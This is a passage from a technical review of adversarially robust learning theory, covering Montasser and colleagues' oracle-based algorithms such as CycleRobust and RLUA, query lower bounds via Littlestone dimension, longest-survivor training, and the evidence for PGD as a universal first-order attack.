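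*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports the highest recent figure for CIFAR-10, 84.3% at radius 0.5 in the $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute changes), against 69.8% for the best earlier method in its comparison. This figure is not comparable with those above, because an $\ell_1$ ball is smaller than an $\ell_2$ ball of the same radius. The method also replaces most of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network near each input. Its certificate is as strict as an ordinary smoothing certificate only if the calculation also bounds the error of the approximation.

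### Perturbations outside the set

Even a perfect certificate gives no information about inputs outside its perturbation set, and the usual sets are smaller than they may seem. The perturbation in the panda image, the best-known adversarial example in the field, changes each of about 150,000 values by roughly one 8-bit step. With values scaled from 0 to 1, its $\ell_2$ length is about 1.5, three times the radius at which smoothed classifiers certified 49% and 56% of ImageNet images, so those certificates do not cover it. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel usually produces an even larger $\ell_2$ change, although nobody would notice it.

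Unlike smoothing, the learning theorems allow any perturbation set, so a developer could in principle include rotations, colour shifts and every other plausible change in $U(x)$. According to the 2026 results, this would not increase the worst-case number of examples. But enlarging the set can raise and never lower $R^*$, the robust risk of the best predictor in the class, and an agnostic guarantee only ensures a robust risk close to $R^*$. A larger set also gives the minimiser more perturbations to check for every training example, and PGD cannot completely check even the simple sets.

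## Guaranteeing robustness when a perfect attack can be queried

A developer may be unable to specify the perturbation set $U$, or may not want to build one particular set into the training code. Montasser and colleagues therefore asked what a learner can guarantee if it knows nothing about $U$ in advance and can only test predictors against an attack. In the most favourable case, the attack is perfect, and the robust risk can still be bounded. But this is possible for fewer classes of predictors than when $U$ is known, and the learner needs queries to the attack as well as training examples.

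### What the oracle returns

A perfect attack oracle takes a predictor and a labelled example and either returns a successful perturbation or certifies that none exists. The learner may submit any predictor, including one it would never release, and any labelled example, whether or not it comes from the training set. The same query always gets the same answer.

The certificate covers all of $U(x)$, even if the set is infinite, but it applies to a single predictor, so the learner has to query again whenever the predictor changes. When the oracle returns a perturbation, it can be any one that the predictor misclassifies, and it may reveal very little about the rest of the set.

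### The CycleRobust algorithm

CycleRobust, the simpler of Montasser and colleagues' two main algorithms, combines the oracle with an online learner, which builds a predictor from a growing list of labelled inputs. The learner must be conservative, meaning it changes its predictor only after a mistake. One suitable learner is Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm, which has the smallest possible mistake bound, equal to the Littlestone dimension $\mathrm{lit}(H)$ of the class $H$. For each new input, it groups the remaining predictors by the label they give it and answers with the label whose group has the larger Littlestone dimension.

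With $m$ training examples, CycleRobust works as follows:

1. Start with an empty list $Z$ and the online learner's initial predictor $h$.
2. Begin a pass over the training set and mark it as clean.
3. For each example $(x_i,y_i)$ in turn, submit $h$ and the example to the oracle.
4. If the oracle certifies the example, leave $h$ alone and go to the next one.
5. If the oracle returns a perturbation $z$, add $(z,y_i)$ to $Z$, let the online learner update $h$, and mark the pass as not clean. Then go to the next example.
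6. After the last example, return $h$ if the pass is still clean. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

The repeated passes are necessary because an update that fixes one example can break another that the oracle has already certified. This happens in the following run, where the thresholds are the whole numbers from 1 to 16. The three training examples are the input 14, labeled +1, and the inputs 5 and 7, labeled −1. The attacker can move an input by up to 3 in whole steps, but the learner does not know this. The online learner predicts by majority vote of the thresholds still possible and answers +1 in a tie, so it starts with threshold 8.

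| Pass | Current threshold | Example | Oracle's answer | Thresholds still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 14 (+1) | certifies | 1 to 16 |
| 1 | 8 | 5 (−1) | returns 8 | 9 to 16 |
| 1 | 12 | 7 (−1) | certifies | 9 to 16 |
| 2 | 12 | 14 (+1) | returns 11 | 9 to 11 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 (−1) | certifies | 9 to 11 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 (−1) | returns 10 | 11 |
| 3 | 11 | 14, 5 and 7 | certifies all three | 11 |

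In the first pass, the oracle certifies 14 because every number from 11 to 17 lies above the threshold of 8. The perturbation returned for 5 then moves the threshold to 12, so in the second pass the attacker can push 14 down to 11, which is now below the threshold. The run ends with threshold 11, the only one of the 16 that makes no robust error on this sample. It took nine queries, three of which returned a perturbation.

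Like adversarial training, the loop attacks the current model and then corrects it. But CycleRobust keeps every perturbation it has found and stops only when the oracle has certified the same predictor on every training example. Montasser and colleagues point out that no comparable guarantee was known for adversarial training, even against the attack used in training.

### How many examples and queries it needs

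In the realizable case, some predictor in the class has the correct label on every perturbation the oracle can return. The online learner therefore makes at most $\mathrm{lit}(H)$ mistakes, whichever perturbations the oracle chooses. Every pass that is not clean includes at least one mistake, so there are at most $\mathrm{lit}(H)$ such passes before the final clean one. The total is at most $m(\mathrm{lit}(H)+1)$ queries, which is 15 for 16 thresholds and three examples. Montasser and colleagues give $m\,\mathrm{lit}(H)$, which leaves out the final pass. The mistake bound also limits the number of successful attacks on a model that is updated after release.

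This shows that the predictor makes no robust error on the training set. To show that it also does well on new inputs, Montasser and colleagues use the fact that only a few training examples affect the result. Let $k=\mathrm{lit}(H)$. The online learner changes its predictor at most $k$ times, so at most $k$ training examples cause a change. Deleting any of the others leaves the output the same. For instance, if the sample above also contained the number 2 with label −1, the oracle would certify it every time.

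Now divide the $m$ examples into $2k$ equal blocks. The examples that cause changes lie in at most $k$ of these blocks, so running CycleRobust on some $k$ blocks alone gives the same predictor. That predictor is robustly correct on the other $m/2$ examples, which had no influence on it. A predictor with robust risk above $\varepsilon$ would pass this test with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{m/2}$. There are fewer than $4^k$ ways to choose the blocks, so the chance that any choice produces such a predictor is below $4^k e^{-\varepsilon m/2}$. Montasser and colleagues' precise statement is that with probability at least $1-\delta$

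$$R_U(\hat h;D)\le\frac{2}{m-2k}\left(k\ln 4+\ln\frac1\delta\right).$$

For $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.01$, this gives 415 examples and at most 2,075 queries for 16 thresholds. For thresholds stored as 32-bit numbers, where $k=32$, it gives 2,023 examples and at most 66,759 queries.

Using more examples can reduce the number of queries. OnePassRobust, a variant in Montasser's 2023 thesis, goes through the sample only once and relies on a predictor that the attack has failed to fool on many examples in a row. It needs at most $\frac{2k}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{k}{\delta}$ examples and queries the attack once for each. For 32-bit thresholds, that is about 10,300 examples and as many queries.

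These results assume the realizable case, in which some predictor in the class is robust on every example. Otherwise, the limit on mistakes no longer holds, and CycleRobust may never complete a clean pass. For finite classes without such a predictor, Montasser and colleagues use a weighted majority vote. Whenever the oracle finds a perturbation that fools the vote, the learner reduces the weight of every predictor that is wrong on it. Those predictors hold at least half of the total weight, so the total shrinks quickly, while the best predictor loses weight only when it is wrong. The method, which they extend to infinite classes of finite Littlestone dimension, guarantees a robust risk of at most $2R^*+\varepsilon$, where $R^*$ is the smallest robust risk in the class. If the best threshold has a robust risk of 10%, as in the earlier example with evenly spread inputs, the guarantee is 20%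 plus $\varepsilon$. Another of their algorithms achieves $R^*+\varepsilon$, but it searches all $2^m$ subsets of the sample for the largest one on which zero robust error is possible.

### Fewer examples with RLUA and bagging

With a known perturbation set, the number of examples depends only on the VC dimension $d$, whereas CycleRobust's requirement grows with the Littlestone dimension. Montasser and colleagues' other main algorithm, RLUA (Robust Learner against Unknown Adversaries), avoids this by collecting much more information about the perturbation set:

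1. Run CycleRobust on every subset of $n$ training examples, for a suitable $n$, and keep all the resulting predictors.
2. For each training example, use the oracle to build a finite list of perturbations that represents all of $U(x)$.
3. Apply boosting to these lists. In each round, draw $n$ perturbations at random, with more weight on those that earlier rounds got wrong, and look up the predictor from step 1 for the training examples they came from.
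4. Return a majority vote of about $d^*$ of the chosen predictors that makes no robust error on the sample, where $d^*$ is the dual VC dimension.

A finite list is enough in step 2 because two perturbations are interchangeable if every stored predictor gives them the same label. To find a perturbation not yet represented, the learner submits an artificial predictor that labels an input correctly if it is interchangeable with one on the list, and incorrectly otherwise. The oracle must then either return a new kind of perturbation or certify that none is left.

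Suppose the stored predictors are the thresholds 8 and 12, and the training example is 14 with label +1. The list starts with 14, which both thresholds classify correctly, so the artificial predictor predicts +1 from 12 upwards and −1 below. The oracle returns 11, which threshold 8 classifies correctly and threshold 12 misclassifies. Once 11 is on the list, the artificial predictor predicts +1 from 8 upwards, and the oracle certifies it. Two queries reduced the seven perturbations to two, and would also have sufficed if the attacker could make fractional moves.

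RLUA needs on the order of $d\,d^{*2}/\varepsilon$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, and this does not depend on the Littlestone dimension. One reason for the extra factors of $d^*$ is that the online learner returns majority votes of about $d^*$ class members, which form a richer class than $H$. The number of queries is much worse, of order

$$2^{O(d^2d^{*2}\log^2 d^*)}\,\mathrm{lit}(H).$$

If both dimensions are 5, the exponent is already 625 without its constant and logarithm, and $2^{625}$ is more than $10^{188}$.

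In August 2026, Montasser reduced the exponential factor to a polynomial in $d$ and $d^*$, still multiplied by $\mathrm{lit}(H)$. This follows from his theorem on bagging, with CycleRobust as the robust minimiser. CycleRobust can fill that role because its output makes no robust error on the examples it receives. He states the result without a separate proof, but the number of queries can be roughly estimated. Bagging trains about $d^*$ voters, each on about $d\,d^*/\varepsilon$ examples, with up to $\mathrm{lit}(H)+1$ queries per example, for a total of $d\,d^{*2}\,\mathrm{lit}(H)/\varepsilon$ queries up to logarithmic factors. If both dimensions are 5, the factor multiplying $\mathrm{lit}(H)/\varepsilon$ is 125.

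Bagging also makes the oracle easier to build. RLUA's artificial predictors combine the outputs of a huge number of stored predictors, so the oracle has to analyse functions far more complicated than those in the class. With bagging, it only has to analyse the predictors that the online learner produces. Montasser and colleagues asked in 2021 for a polynomial bound of this kind, and also asked whether the polynomial could depend on $d$ alone. The new bound leaves the second question open.

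### Why the Littlestone dimension cannot be avoided

Every query bound above depends on the Littlestone dimension. Montasser and colleagues prove that some dependence on it is unavoidable, even for a learner that knows the data distribution exactly. Their construction uses a single distribution and many possible perturbation sets.

Take the whole numbers from 1 to 1,024, with a threshold at each of them. Only two inputs ever occur, each half the time: the number 1 with label −1, and the number 1,024 with label +1. Somewhere between them is a cut $a$, which can be any number from 2 to 1,024. An attacker who receives the input 1 can submit any number below $a$, and an attacker who receives 1,024 can submit any number from $a$ upwards:

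$$U_a(1)=\{1,\dots,a-1\},\qquad U_a(1024)=\{a,\dots,1024\}.$$

The threshold at $a$ has zero robust risk. Any predictor that labels even one of the 1,024 numbers differently has a robust risk of at least 50%, because that number is a perturbation of one of the two inputs. The learner therefore has to find $a$ exactly. More data cannot help, because every training example is one of the same two inputs.

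The oracle in the proof reveals as little as the definition allows. Suppose the learner submits the threshold $t$ with the input 1. If $t$ is below $a$, the attacker can reach every number from $t$ to $a-1$, and the predictor wrongly labels all of them +1. The oracle returns the smallest, $t$, so the learner discovers only that $a$ is larger than $t$. Otherwise, the oracle certifies the predictor, and the learner discovers that $a$ is at most $t$. An oracle that returned the largest misclassified number would reveal $a-1$ in one query if the learner submitted the threshold 1, but a guarantee for every perfect oracle must also hold for the one in the proof.

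Montasser and colleagues' general result applies to every class that contains $T$ thresholds, meaning $T$ inputs and $T$ predictors that label them in the same staircase pattern. Some perturbation set then forces the learner to make at least

$$\tfrac12\log_2(T-1)$$

queries. For 1,024 thresholds, this is about 5. A direct count gives a higher number in this example. Each query has two possible answers, so nine queries can distinguish at most 512 of the 1,023 possible cuts, and the learner may need ten. Bisection never needs more than ten.

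For thresholds, the number of queries must therefore grow in proportion to the Littlestone dimension. The known lower bound for other classes is much weaker, because a class of Littlestone dimension $k$ is only guaranteed to contain about $\log_2 k$ thresholds. The bound therefore grows like $\log\log k$. With $k=65{,}536$, the class contains at least 16 thresholds and the learner needs at least two queries, whereas CycleRobust may make tens of thousands of queries per training example. Montasser and colleagues leave open whether every class needs a number of queries proportional to its Littlestone dimension.

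A class is robustly learnable from a perfect attack oracle, whatever the perturbation set, exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. CycleRobust learns every class with finite Littlestone dimension. A class with infinite Littlestone dimension contains arbitrarily many thresholds, so even the weak bound implies that, for any fixed number of queries, some perturbation set requires more.

The class of all thresholds on the real line has infinite Littlestone dimension. It is learnable when the perturbation set is known, by Hanneke and Shaeiri's theorem, but with only the oracle, no number of examples and queries is enough for every perturbation set. Linear predictors also have infinite Littlestone dimension, but Montasser and colleagues cite an earlier method that learns them efficiently from a perfect oracle for many perturbation sets. How many queries it makes depends on the number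 of bits needed to store the numbers, and it also requires a procedure for exploring the perturbation set.

These impossibility results allow every perturbation set, including the odd ones used in the construction, where an attacker can turn 1 into 500 but perhaps not into 501. A developer usually knows more about what an attacker can do. *Robust Online Learning (2026)* studies learning from examples that arrive one at a time, when the learner knows that the perturbation set is one of finitely many candidates. The bounds on mistakes then grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The paper leaves open the cases where the collection of candidates is infinite but structured, and where the learner has only an oracle. Montasser and colleagues likewise ask for query bounds that depend on how complicated the actual perturbation set is.

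### Combining several perturbation sets

A developer who has perfect oracles for small pixel changes, rotations and colour shifts can combine them into a perfect oracle for the union of the three sets. The combined oracle calls them in a fixed order, returns the first perturbation found, and certifies the example only if all three do. CycleRobust can use it unchanged, and the limit on the number of mistakes stays the same because it holds for every perturbation set. With $k$ sets, each query takes at most $k$ calls, so the run with 16 thresholds and three examples would need at most 45 calls instead of 15.

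The union contains rotated images and images with changed pixels, but not images that an attacker has rotated and then changed. Those form a larger set, which needs its own oracle. In the realizable case, a single predictor must also be robust to all the sets, and a class may contain a robust predictor for each set but none for the union. The certificates must also be perfect, because if the rotation oracle can miss a harmful rotation, the combined certificate no longer covers rotations.

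### Building a perfect oracle

The learner does not need to know the perturbation set, but whoever programs the oracle does. This arrangement is still useful because the developer can change the set without rewriting the training algorithm. It does not help when nobody can specify the set exactly, as with "all images that look the same to a person". Montasser and colleagues expect only approximate oracles for such sets.

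They describe perfect oracles as generally intractable, even for simple sets. In the panda photograph, each of about 150,000 values could go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, which gives more than $10^{71{,}000}$ images. An oracle cannot try them all, so it has to use the structure of the network. PGD does this by following the gradient, but its failure to find an attack does not certify that none exists, and CycleRobust needs that certificate before it can stop.

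A verifier comes closest to a perfect oracle. An exact verifier that runs to completion either finds a harmful perturbation or proves that none exists, as the definition requires. But exact methods scale poorly, which matters even more here because CycleRobust would have to run one on every example in every pass. A conservative verifier such as interval bound propagation may neither certify an example nor produce a perturbation. The online learner then has no perturbation to learn from, and the pass is not clean. Running PGD before the verifier makes this less common but does not rule it out.

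The online learner is another obstacle, because nobody has shown that retraining a neural network on all the perturbations found so far keeps the number of mistakes within the Littlestone dimension. The dimension may also be very large. A network with a million 32-bit parameters can represent at most $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ predictors, so its Littlestone dimension is at most 32 million. If the dimension were that large, the bound for CycleRobust would require about 1.8 billion examples for a robust risk of 5%.

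A developer can still run the same loop with PGD in place of the oracle. The loop may well end in a clean pass, but that would show only that PGD found no harmful perturbation of the training examples.

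## Guaranteeing robustness to the one attack used in training

Most developers have only an imperfect attack, such as PGD. Montasser and colleagues model this with a single attacker $A$. The learner receives random training examples and may call $A$ with any predictor and any labelled example. Each call returns one altered input, and the learner can check whether it fools the predictor. If the input does not fool the predictor, the learner knows only that $A$ failed.

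The goal is therefore a small attack error, $\mathrm{err}_A(\hat h;D)\le\varepsilon$, not a small robust risk. The attacker may make random choices, as PGD does when it starts from a random point, but it must use the same procedure after release, including the same number of steps for PGD. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network made more errors under 20 steps than under 7, so a guarantee for the shorter attack need not hold for the longer one.

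### Why training against an attack is not enough

Robustness to the training attack is hard to guarantee because the perturbations that the attack finds change with the predictor. Suppose a developer stores 10,000 perturbations that fooled earlier networks and trains a new network until it classifies all the perturbed inputs correctly. Running the same attack on the new network may return different perturbations.

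The developer can attack the final network again on all the training examples. If every attack fails, the network's attack error on the training set is zero, but its attack error on new inputs may still be large. This happens with the class of 100 weak inputs described earlier, even if the attacker is perfect. Something similar happens in practice. Montasser and colleagues cite a 2018 finding that common forms of adversarial training do not make deep networks robust to future PGD attacks. Montasser describes this as severe overfitting, with few robust errors on the training data and many on new data.

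A related problem arises when people react to a predictor, as when loan applicants adjust their behaviour to a scoring rule. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) finds that learning is impossible if the learner sees only data from before the reaction and the reaction can be arbitrary. A learner that can call the attacker is better off because it can observe the reaction to each predictor it tries.

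### The longest-survivor algorithm

Montasser and colleagues obtain a guarantee by testing each predictor on examples that had no influence on it. They use a technique from 1986, called the longest survivor, together with the same kind of conservative online learner as in CycleRobust:

1. Start with the online learner's initial predictor $\hat h$ and set a counter to zero.
2. Take the next unused training example and call $A$ with $\hat h$ and this example.
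3. If $\hat h$ classifies the returned input correctly, add one to the counter.
4. If not, give the returned input and its correct label to the online learner, which updates $\hat h$, and reset the counter to zero.
5. Return $\hat h$ when the counter reaches $L$. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

The proof assumes that some predictor in the class $H$ is correct on every allowed perturbation. Every labelled input that the online learner receives then agrees with this predictor, so the learner makes at most $k=\mathrm{lit}(H)$ mistakes, however strong or weak the attack is. The algorithm therefore tries at most $k+1$ predictors. It tests each one on at most $L$ examples until it fails or is accepted, calling the attacker once per example, so it stops after at most $(k+1)L$ examples.

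It remains to show that the winner is probably good. Consider one of the predictors, and suppose its attack error is above $\varepsilon$. The algorithm chose it using earlier examples only, so each new example gives the attack an independent chance of more than $\varepsilon$ to succeed. The predictor survives $L$ attacks in a row with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^L$. With at most $k+1$ predictors, the probability that any bad one survives is at most

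$$(k+1)(1-\varepsilon)^L\le(k+1)e^{-\varepsilon L}.$$

This is at most $\delta$ if

$$L\ge\frac1\varepsilon\ln\frac{k+1}{\delta}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the returned predictor has an attack error of at most $\varepsilon$. The number of examples and the number of calls are both of order $\frac{k}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{k}{\delta}$.

Suppose the online learner makes at most 10 mistakes and both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are 0.05. Then $L$ is $20\ln 220$, or 108 after rounding up. A predictor has to survive 108 fresh examples in a row, and $11\times108=1{,}188$ examples are always enough to find one that does. If the developer had fixed a single predictor in advance, it would have needed to survive only 60 examples for the same confidence. The other 48 are needed because any of up to 11 predictors could pass by luck.

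The examples must be fresh. If the algorithm went through the same 1,188 examples repeatedly, the surviving predictor would already depend on some of them, and the probability $(1-\varepsilon)^L$ would no longer apply. Reusing examples requires a different proof, which the block argument for CycleRobust provides for a deterministic attacker, because it relies only on the same query always getting the same answer. With the numbers above, CycleRobust needs 695 examples but up to 7,645 calls to the attacker. For PGD, where each call takes many gradient computations, returning the longest survivor may well take less computation.

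### Using the survival test without a mistake bound

A neural network has no useful mistake bound, so a developer cannot calculate $L$ from the formula above. But a small change to the algorithm removes the need for one. Let the $j$-th predictor win only if it survives

$$L_j=\frac1\varepsilon\ln\frac{j(j+1)}{\delta}$$

fresh attacks in a row, rounded up. The probability that the $j$-th predictor is bad and still wins is then at most $\delta/(j(j+1))$. These probabilities add up to at most $\delta$ over all $j$, however many predictors the developer tries. With the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ as before, the first predictor has to survive 74 attacks and the thousandth 337.

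This version doesn't require a good online learner or a class that contains a robust predictor. The guarantee holds if it returns a predictor, but it may never return one. A network with an attack error of 10% survives 108 attacks in a row about once in 87,000 attempts, and the best networks for a task may have a much higher attack error.

Such a developer can still measure the attack error of the finished network. If PGD fools it on 1,000 of 10,000 fresh images, the attack error is 10%, plus or minus about 0.6 percentage points at 95% confidence. The images must not have influenced the network or the choice between several networks. Unlike the learning theorem, this measurement does not guarantee in advance that training will succeed.

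### Why the guarantee does not cover another attacker

The weakest possible attacker returns every input unchanged. Its attack error is the ordinary error rate, so guaranteeing robustness to it only guarantees accuracy on unaltered inputs.

Suppose a fire alarm reads two smoke sensors that are always right unless someone tampers with them. The class contains two predictors, one that follows sensor 1 and one that follows sensor 2, and an attacker may falsify only sensor 2. The predictor that follows sensor 1 has zero robust risk, so the assumption of the longest-survivor proof holds. But if the online learner starts with the predictor that follows sensor 2, and the training attacker returns every input unchanged, that predictor survives every call and the algorithm returns it after 74 examples. Its attack error is zero against the training attacker and 100% against an attacker that always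 falsifies sensor 2.

A better learning algorithm would not solve this, because training against this attacker gives no information about which sensor is exposed. Suppose sensor 1 reports smoke and sensor 2 does not. If sensor 2 is exposed, there is smoke, and if sensor 1 is exposed, there is none. Any answer the predictor gives is wrong in one of the two cases. The same is true when the readings are swapped. If smoke and no smoke are equally common, then in at least one of the two cases an attacker can fool the predictor on at least half of all inputs, regardless of the number of training examples.

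Training against a stronger attacker can have the same problem. Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained networks, for example, were vulnerable to PGD. Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that their model has this problem too, and cite a 2018 demonstration by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner that a different attack can easily defeat predictors trained against a specific one. Montasser and colleagues argue that their method is still useful because it can turn any new attack into a defence without redesigning the training algorithm.

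### A simple condition under which the guarantee carries over

A guarantee does carry over if the new attack rarely succeeds where the old one fails. For a fixed predictor $h$, let $\eta$ be the share of inputs on which it does:

$$\eta=\Pr\big[A_{\mathrm{test}}\text{ fools }h\text{ and }A_{\mathrm{train}}\text{ does not}\big].$$

Every success of the new attack falls either on an input where the old attack also succeeds, or on one where it fails. The first kind makes up at most $\mathrm{err}_{A_{\mathrm{train}}}(h)$ of all inputs, and the second kind makes up $\eta$. Therefore

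$$\mathrm{err}_{A_{\mathrm{test}}}(h)\le\mathrm{err}_{A_{\mathrm{train}}}(h)+\eta.$$

This derivation is elementary and uses no learning theory. If the old attack fools the predictor on 10% of inputs and $\eta$ is 3%, the new attack's error is at most 13%. It may be lower, because the new attack can fail on some inputs where the old one succeeds. An attacker that tries the old attack and then the new one achieves an error of exactly 13%.

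The attackers discussed so far differ in how well they meet this condition. If the training attacker is perfect, $\eta$ is zero for every predictor and every new attack on the same perturbation set. For the attacker that returns inputs unchanged, $\eta$ can be as high as 100%, as with the fire alarm. PGD lies somewhere in between, but that doesn't settle whether its $\eta$ is small against all other gradient attacks.

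The value of $\eta$ has to hold for the final predictor. The two attackers on the line from the first section show why. Before training, they succeed on different inputs, so $\eta$ is 5%. Training against the first attacker reduces its error to zero, and a developer who still used the old $\eta$ would guarantee an error of at most 5% against the second. The actual error is 10%, because $\eta$ has risen to 10%.

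This is a general risk because training selects predictors on which the old attack fails. The attack may fail because the predictor is robust, or because it misses the predictor's weaknesses, in which case $\eta$ rises. The developer therefore needs a bound on $\eta$ that holds for every predictor the training could return. If $\eta$ is at most 3% for all of them, the longest-survivor algorithm with $\varepsilon=0.05$ guarantees an error of at most 8% against the new attack.

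The condition is useful mainly when a mathematical argument bounds $\eta$ for attacks that nobody has run yet. A developer could also estimate $\eta$ by running both attacks on the finished predictor, but could then measure the predictor's error under the new attack directly, so the condition would add little.

### Cases the theorem does not cover

Montasser and colleagues prove a guarantee only for the realizable case. They leave open the agnostic case, where the learner must come within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest attack error in the class. They state their theorem for classes in which some predictor has zero attack error, but their proof assumes zero robust risk. An example shows that this difference matters and that the agnostic definition may be too strict.

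Suppose only two inputs occur, one with label +1 and one with label −1, each half the time, and the attacker may replace either with any point. The class has a million predictors, all of which classify the two inputs correctly. There are also a million other points, and each predictor labels a different one of them +1 and the rest −1. The attacker returns the input unchanged against one secret predictor, which therefore has zero attack error. Against any other predictor, it finds a successful perturbation whenever one exists. Each of those predictors has an attack error of at least 50%, because any label it gives to a point is wrong for one of the two inputs.

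The learner learns nothing about the secret predictor from the attacker's answers until it happens to submit that predictor, so it can only guess and may need hundreds of thousands of calls. The class has Littlestone dimension 1, so the formula above would give a bound of 148 calls. Therefore no bound that depends only on the Littlestone dimension, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ can hold for every attacker under the weaker condition, or under the agnostic definition, which includes this case.

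A more realistic target is the smallest robust risk in the class, $R^*$. The weighted majority vote from the perfect-oracle setting appears to give an attack error of at most $2R^*+\varepsilon$ here too, if the learner returns a randomly chosen predictor from the run, because the proof uses only perturbations that the attack finds.

Another open question is whether the number of examples could depend on the VC dimension alone. Montasser and colleagues note that their approach with a perfect oracle does not work with an imperfect attack. RLUA builds a list to represent all of $U(x)$, but the list may still be incomplete when an imperfect attack finds nothing new. Bagging has a similar difficulty because the majority vote is a different predictor from the voters. Even if each voter withstands the attacks on itself, the attack may find perturbations against the majority vote that it never found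 against any voter.

The theorem also does not cover attackers that change over time. An attacker could return every input unchanged during training and start searching for perturbations only after release, and no survival test would detect this. Montasser and colleagues ask whether similar guarantees are possible for attackers that adapt.

They ask the same about families of attackers. The existing theorem already covers a short list of known attacks, because a procedure that tries each one in turn is itself a single attacker. With five attacks, the example above still needs at most 1,188 examples and 5,940 calls, and the guarantee holds even if the attacker chooses the best of the five for each input. Trying each attack in turn does not work for an infinite family such as the first-order attacks.

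Montasser's 2023 thesis repeats these questions unchanged. The 2026 sample bounds concern known perturbation sets and perfect oracles. A brief search in October 2026 found no later work that settles the questions about agnostic learning, attackers that adapt, or families.

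## Extending a guarantee to all first-order attacks

A single attack could represent the infinite family of first-order attacks if its $\eta$ from the previous section stayed small against every other attack in the family. Mądry and colleagues proposed PGD as such an attack in 2017.

### The case for PGD

PGD climbs the loss until it reaches a local maximum, and a deep network's loss has many local maxima within a single perturbation set. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD nonetheless reaches similar losses from different starting points. They took five images each from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each image, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the perturbation set until the loss levelled off. The final losses for an image lay close together, without outliers, on both normally and adversarially trained networks, although they were much lower on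 the latter.

The runs ended at many separate maxima with similar loss values. These maxima were about as far apart as random points in the perturbation set, and the loss dipped on the line between them. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that first-order attacks, which use only gradients of the loss with respect to the input, will not find much higher maxima than PGD. If they are right, a network that is robust to PGD would be robust to all first-order attacks.

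As further evidence, they attacked PGD-trained networks with the Carlini–Wagner loss, which compares class scores directly. The CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy, the share of test images it classifies correctly under attack, was 46.8% against this attack and 45.8% against 20-step PGD. On MNIST, the figures were 94.0% and 93.2%, with 40 steps for each attack.

Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated maxima with a much higher loss may exist, and argue only that first-order methods would struggle to find them. They call first-order attacks "in some sense, universal for the current practice of deep learning", because practitioners solve most of their optimisation problems with first-order methods. The claim could stop being true if practitioners adopted other methods.

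Random restarts can also miss higher peaks that another first-order attack might find. With 100,000 random starts, PGD would very probably have found any higher peak that it can reach from at least 0.003% of starting points. But an MNIST image has 784 pixels, and a region half as wide as the perturbation set in every pixel takes up only $2^{-784}$ (about $10^{-236}$) of the set's volume. Another attack might reach such a region with a different method of selecting starting points or a different loss.

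Two loss peaks of nearly equal height can also lead to different outcomes, because one may be just high enough to change the network's answer while the other is not. On MNIST, robust accuracy under 40-step PGD fell from 93.2% with one random start to 90.4% with 20. A smooth, predictable rise in the loss also does not indicate how robust a network is. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded PGD runs on 3,000 clothing images per network and found that adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracies had similar average loss curves. The study used only one small architecture.

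The conjecture also leaves open how much better another attack's maxima could be. With a number, it would give a usable bound. Suppose that no first-order attack can reach a cross-entropy loss more than $\tau$ above the loss PGD reaches on the same input. The cross-entropy loss is $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class. If the network misclassifies an input, $p_y$ is at most one half, so the loss is at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.693. Therefore

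$$\Pr[\text{some first-order attack fools } h]\le\Pr[\text{PGD reaches a loss of at least }0.693-\tau].$$

With $\tau=0.1$, the developer would count an image as lost if PGD lowered the probability of the correct class to about 55% or less. The bound also covers an attacker who chooses a different first-order attack for each image. But to use the bound, the developer needs a proof that $\tau$ is small, and restarting PGD cannot provide one.

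### Where the claim is a theorem

For a linear predictor with two labels, a single gradient step gives the worst possible perturbation. Suppose the predictor computes the score $2x_1-x_2$ and answers +1 if the score is at least 0. The input (1, 1) has the correct label +1 and a score of 1, and an attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.4. Lowering the first coordinate by 0.4 reduces the score by 0.8, and raising the second by 0.4 reduces it by another 0.4. The score falls to −0.2, so the attack succeeds.

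No other allowed change lowers the score further, because each coordinate contributes separately and both have moved as far as they can. In general, for weights $w$ and a limit of $r$ per coordinate,

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le r} w\cdot(x+\delta)=w\cdot x-r\|w\|_1,$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The sign of the loss gradient gives the direction of the worst change for every coordinate, so FGSM finds this minimum and is a perfect attack oracle for such predictors.

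With three or more classes, the attacker needs one step for each wrong class. In one example, the input is a single value $x=0$ that may change by up to 0.4. The correct class has a score of 0, and two wrong classes have scores of $3x-1$ and $-3x-1$. At $x=0$, the two wrong classes contribute equal and opposite terms to the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, so the gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the input unchanged. A step aimed at the first wrong class raises its score to 0.2, which changes the prediction to that class.

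For a nonlinear network, the same calculation gives an estimate. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) states it as the original loss plus $r$ times the dual norm of the gradient, which is the sum of absolute values when the limit applies to each coordinate. If the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of Euclidean distance and no allowed perturbation is longer than $D$, the estimate is wrong by at most $\beta D^2/2$ at any allowed point, so a single step comes within $\beta D^2$ of the highest loss. For CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 values and a limit of 8/255 each, $D^2$ is about 3. Guaranteeing a loss within 0.1 of the maximum would therefore require a $\beta$ of at most about 0.03. *PAD* (2023) makes a similar smoothness assumption to bound the gap between a gradient attack and the best attack on malware detectors. Networks with ReLU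 units, which replace negative values with zero, violate the assumption because their gradients jump.

*Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2020) proves that, on networks with one hidden layer, PGD gets close to a local maximum of the loss with high probability, in a number of steps that grows like $1/\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. The result assumes smooth activations, a quadratic loss, random weights and a small limit on the Euclidean length of the perturbation. The proof shows that the gradient does not vanish inside the perturbation set, so every step there raises the loss, and that the boundary has no saddle points where PGD could get stuck.

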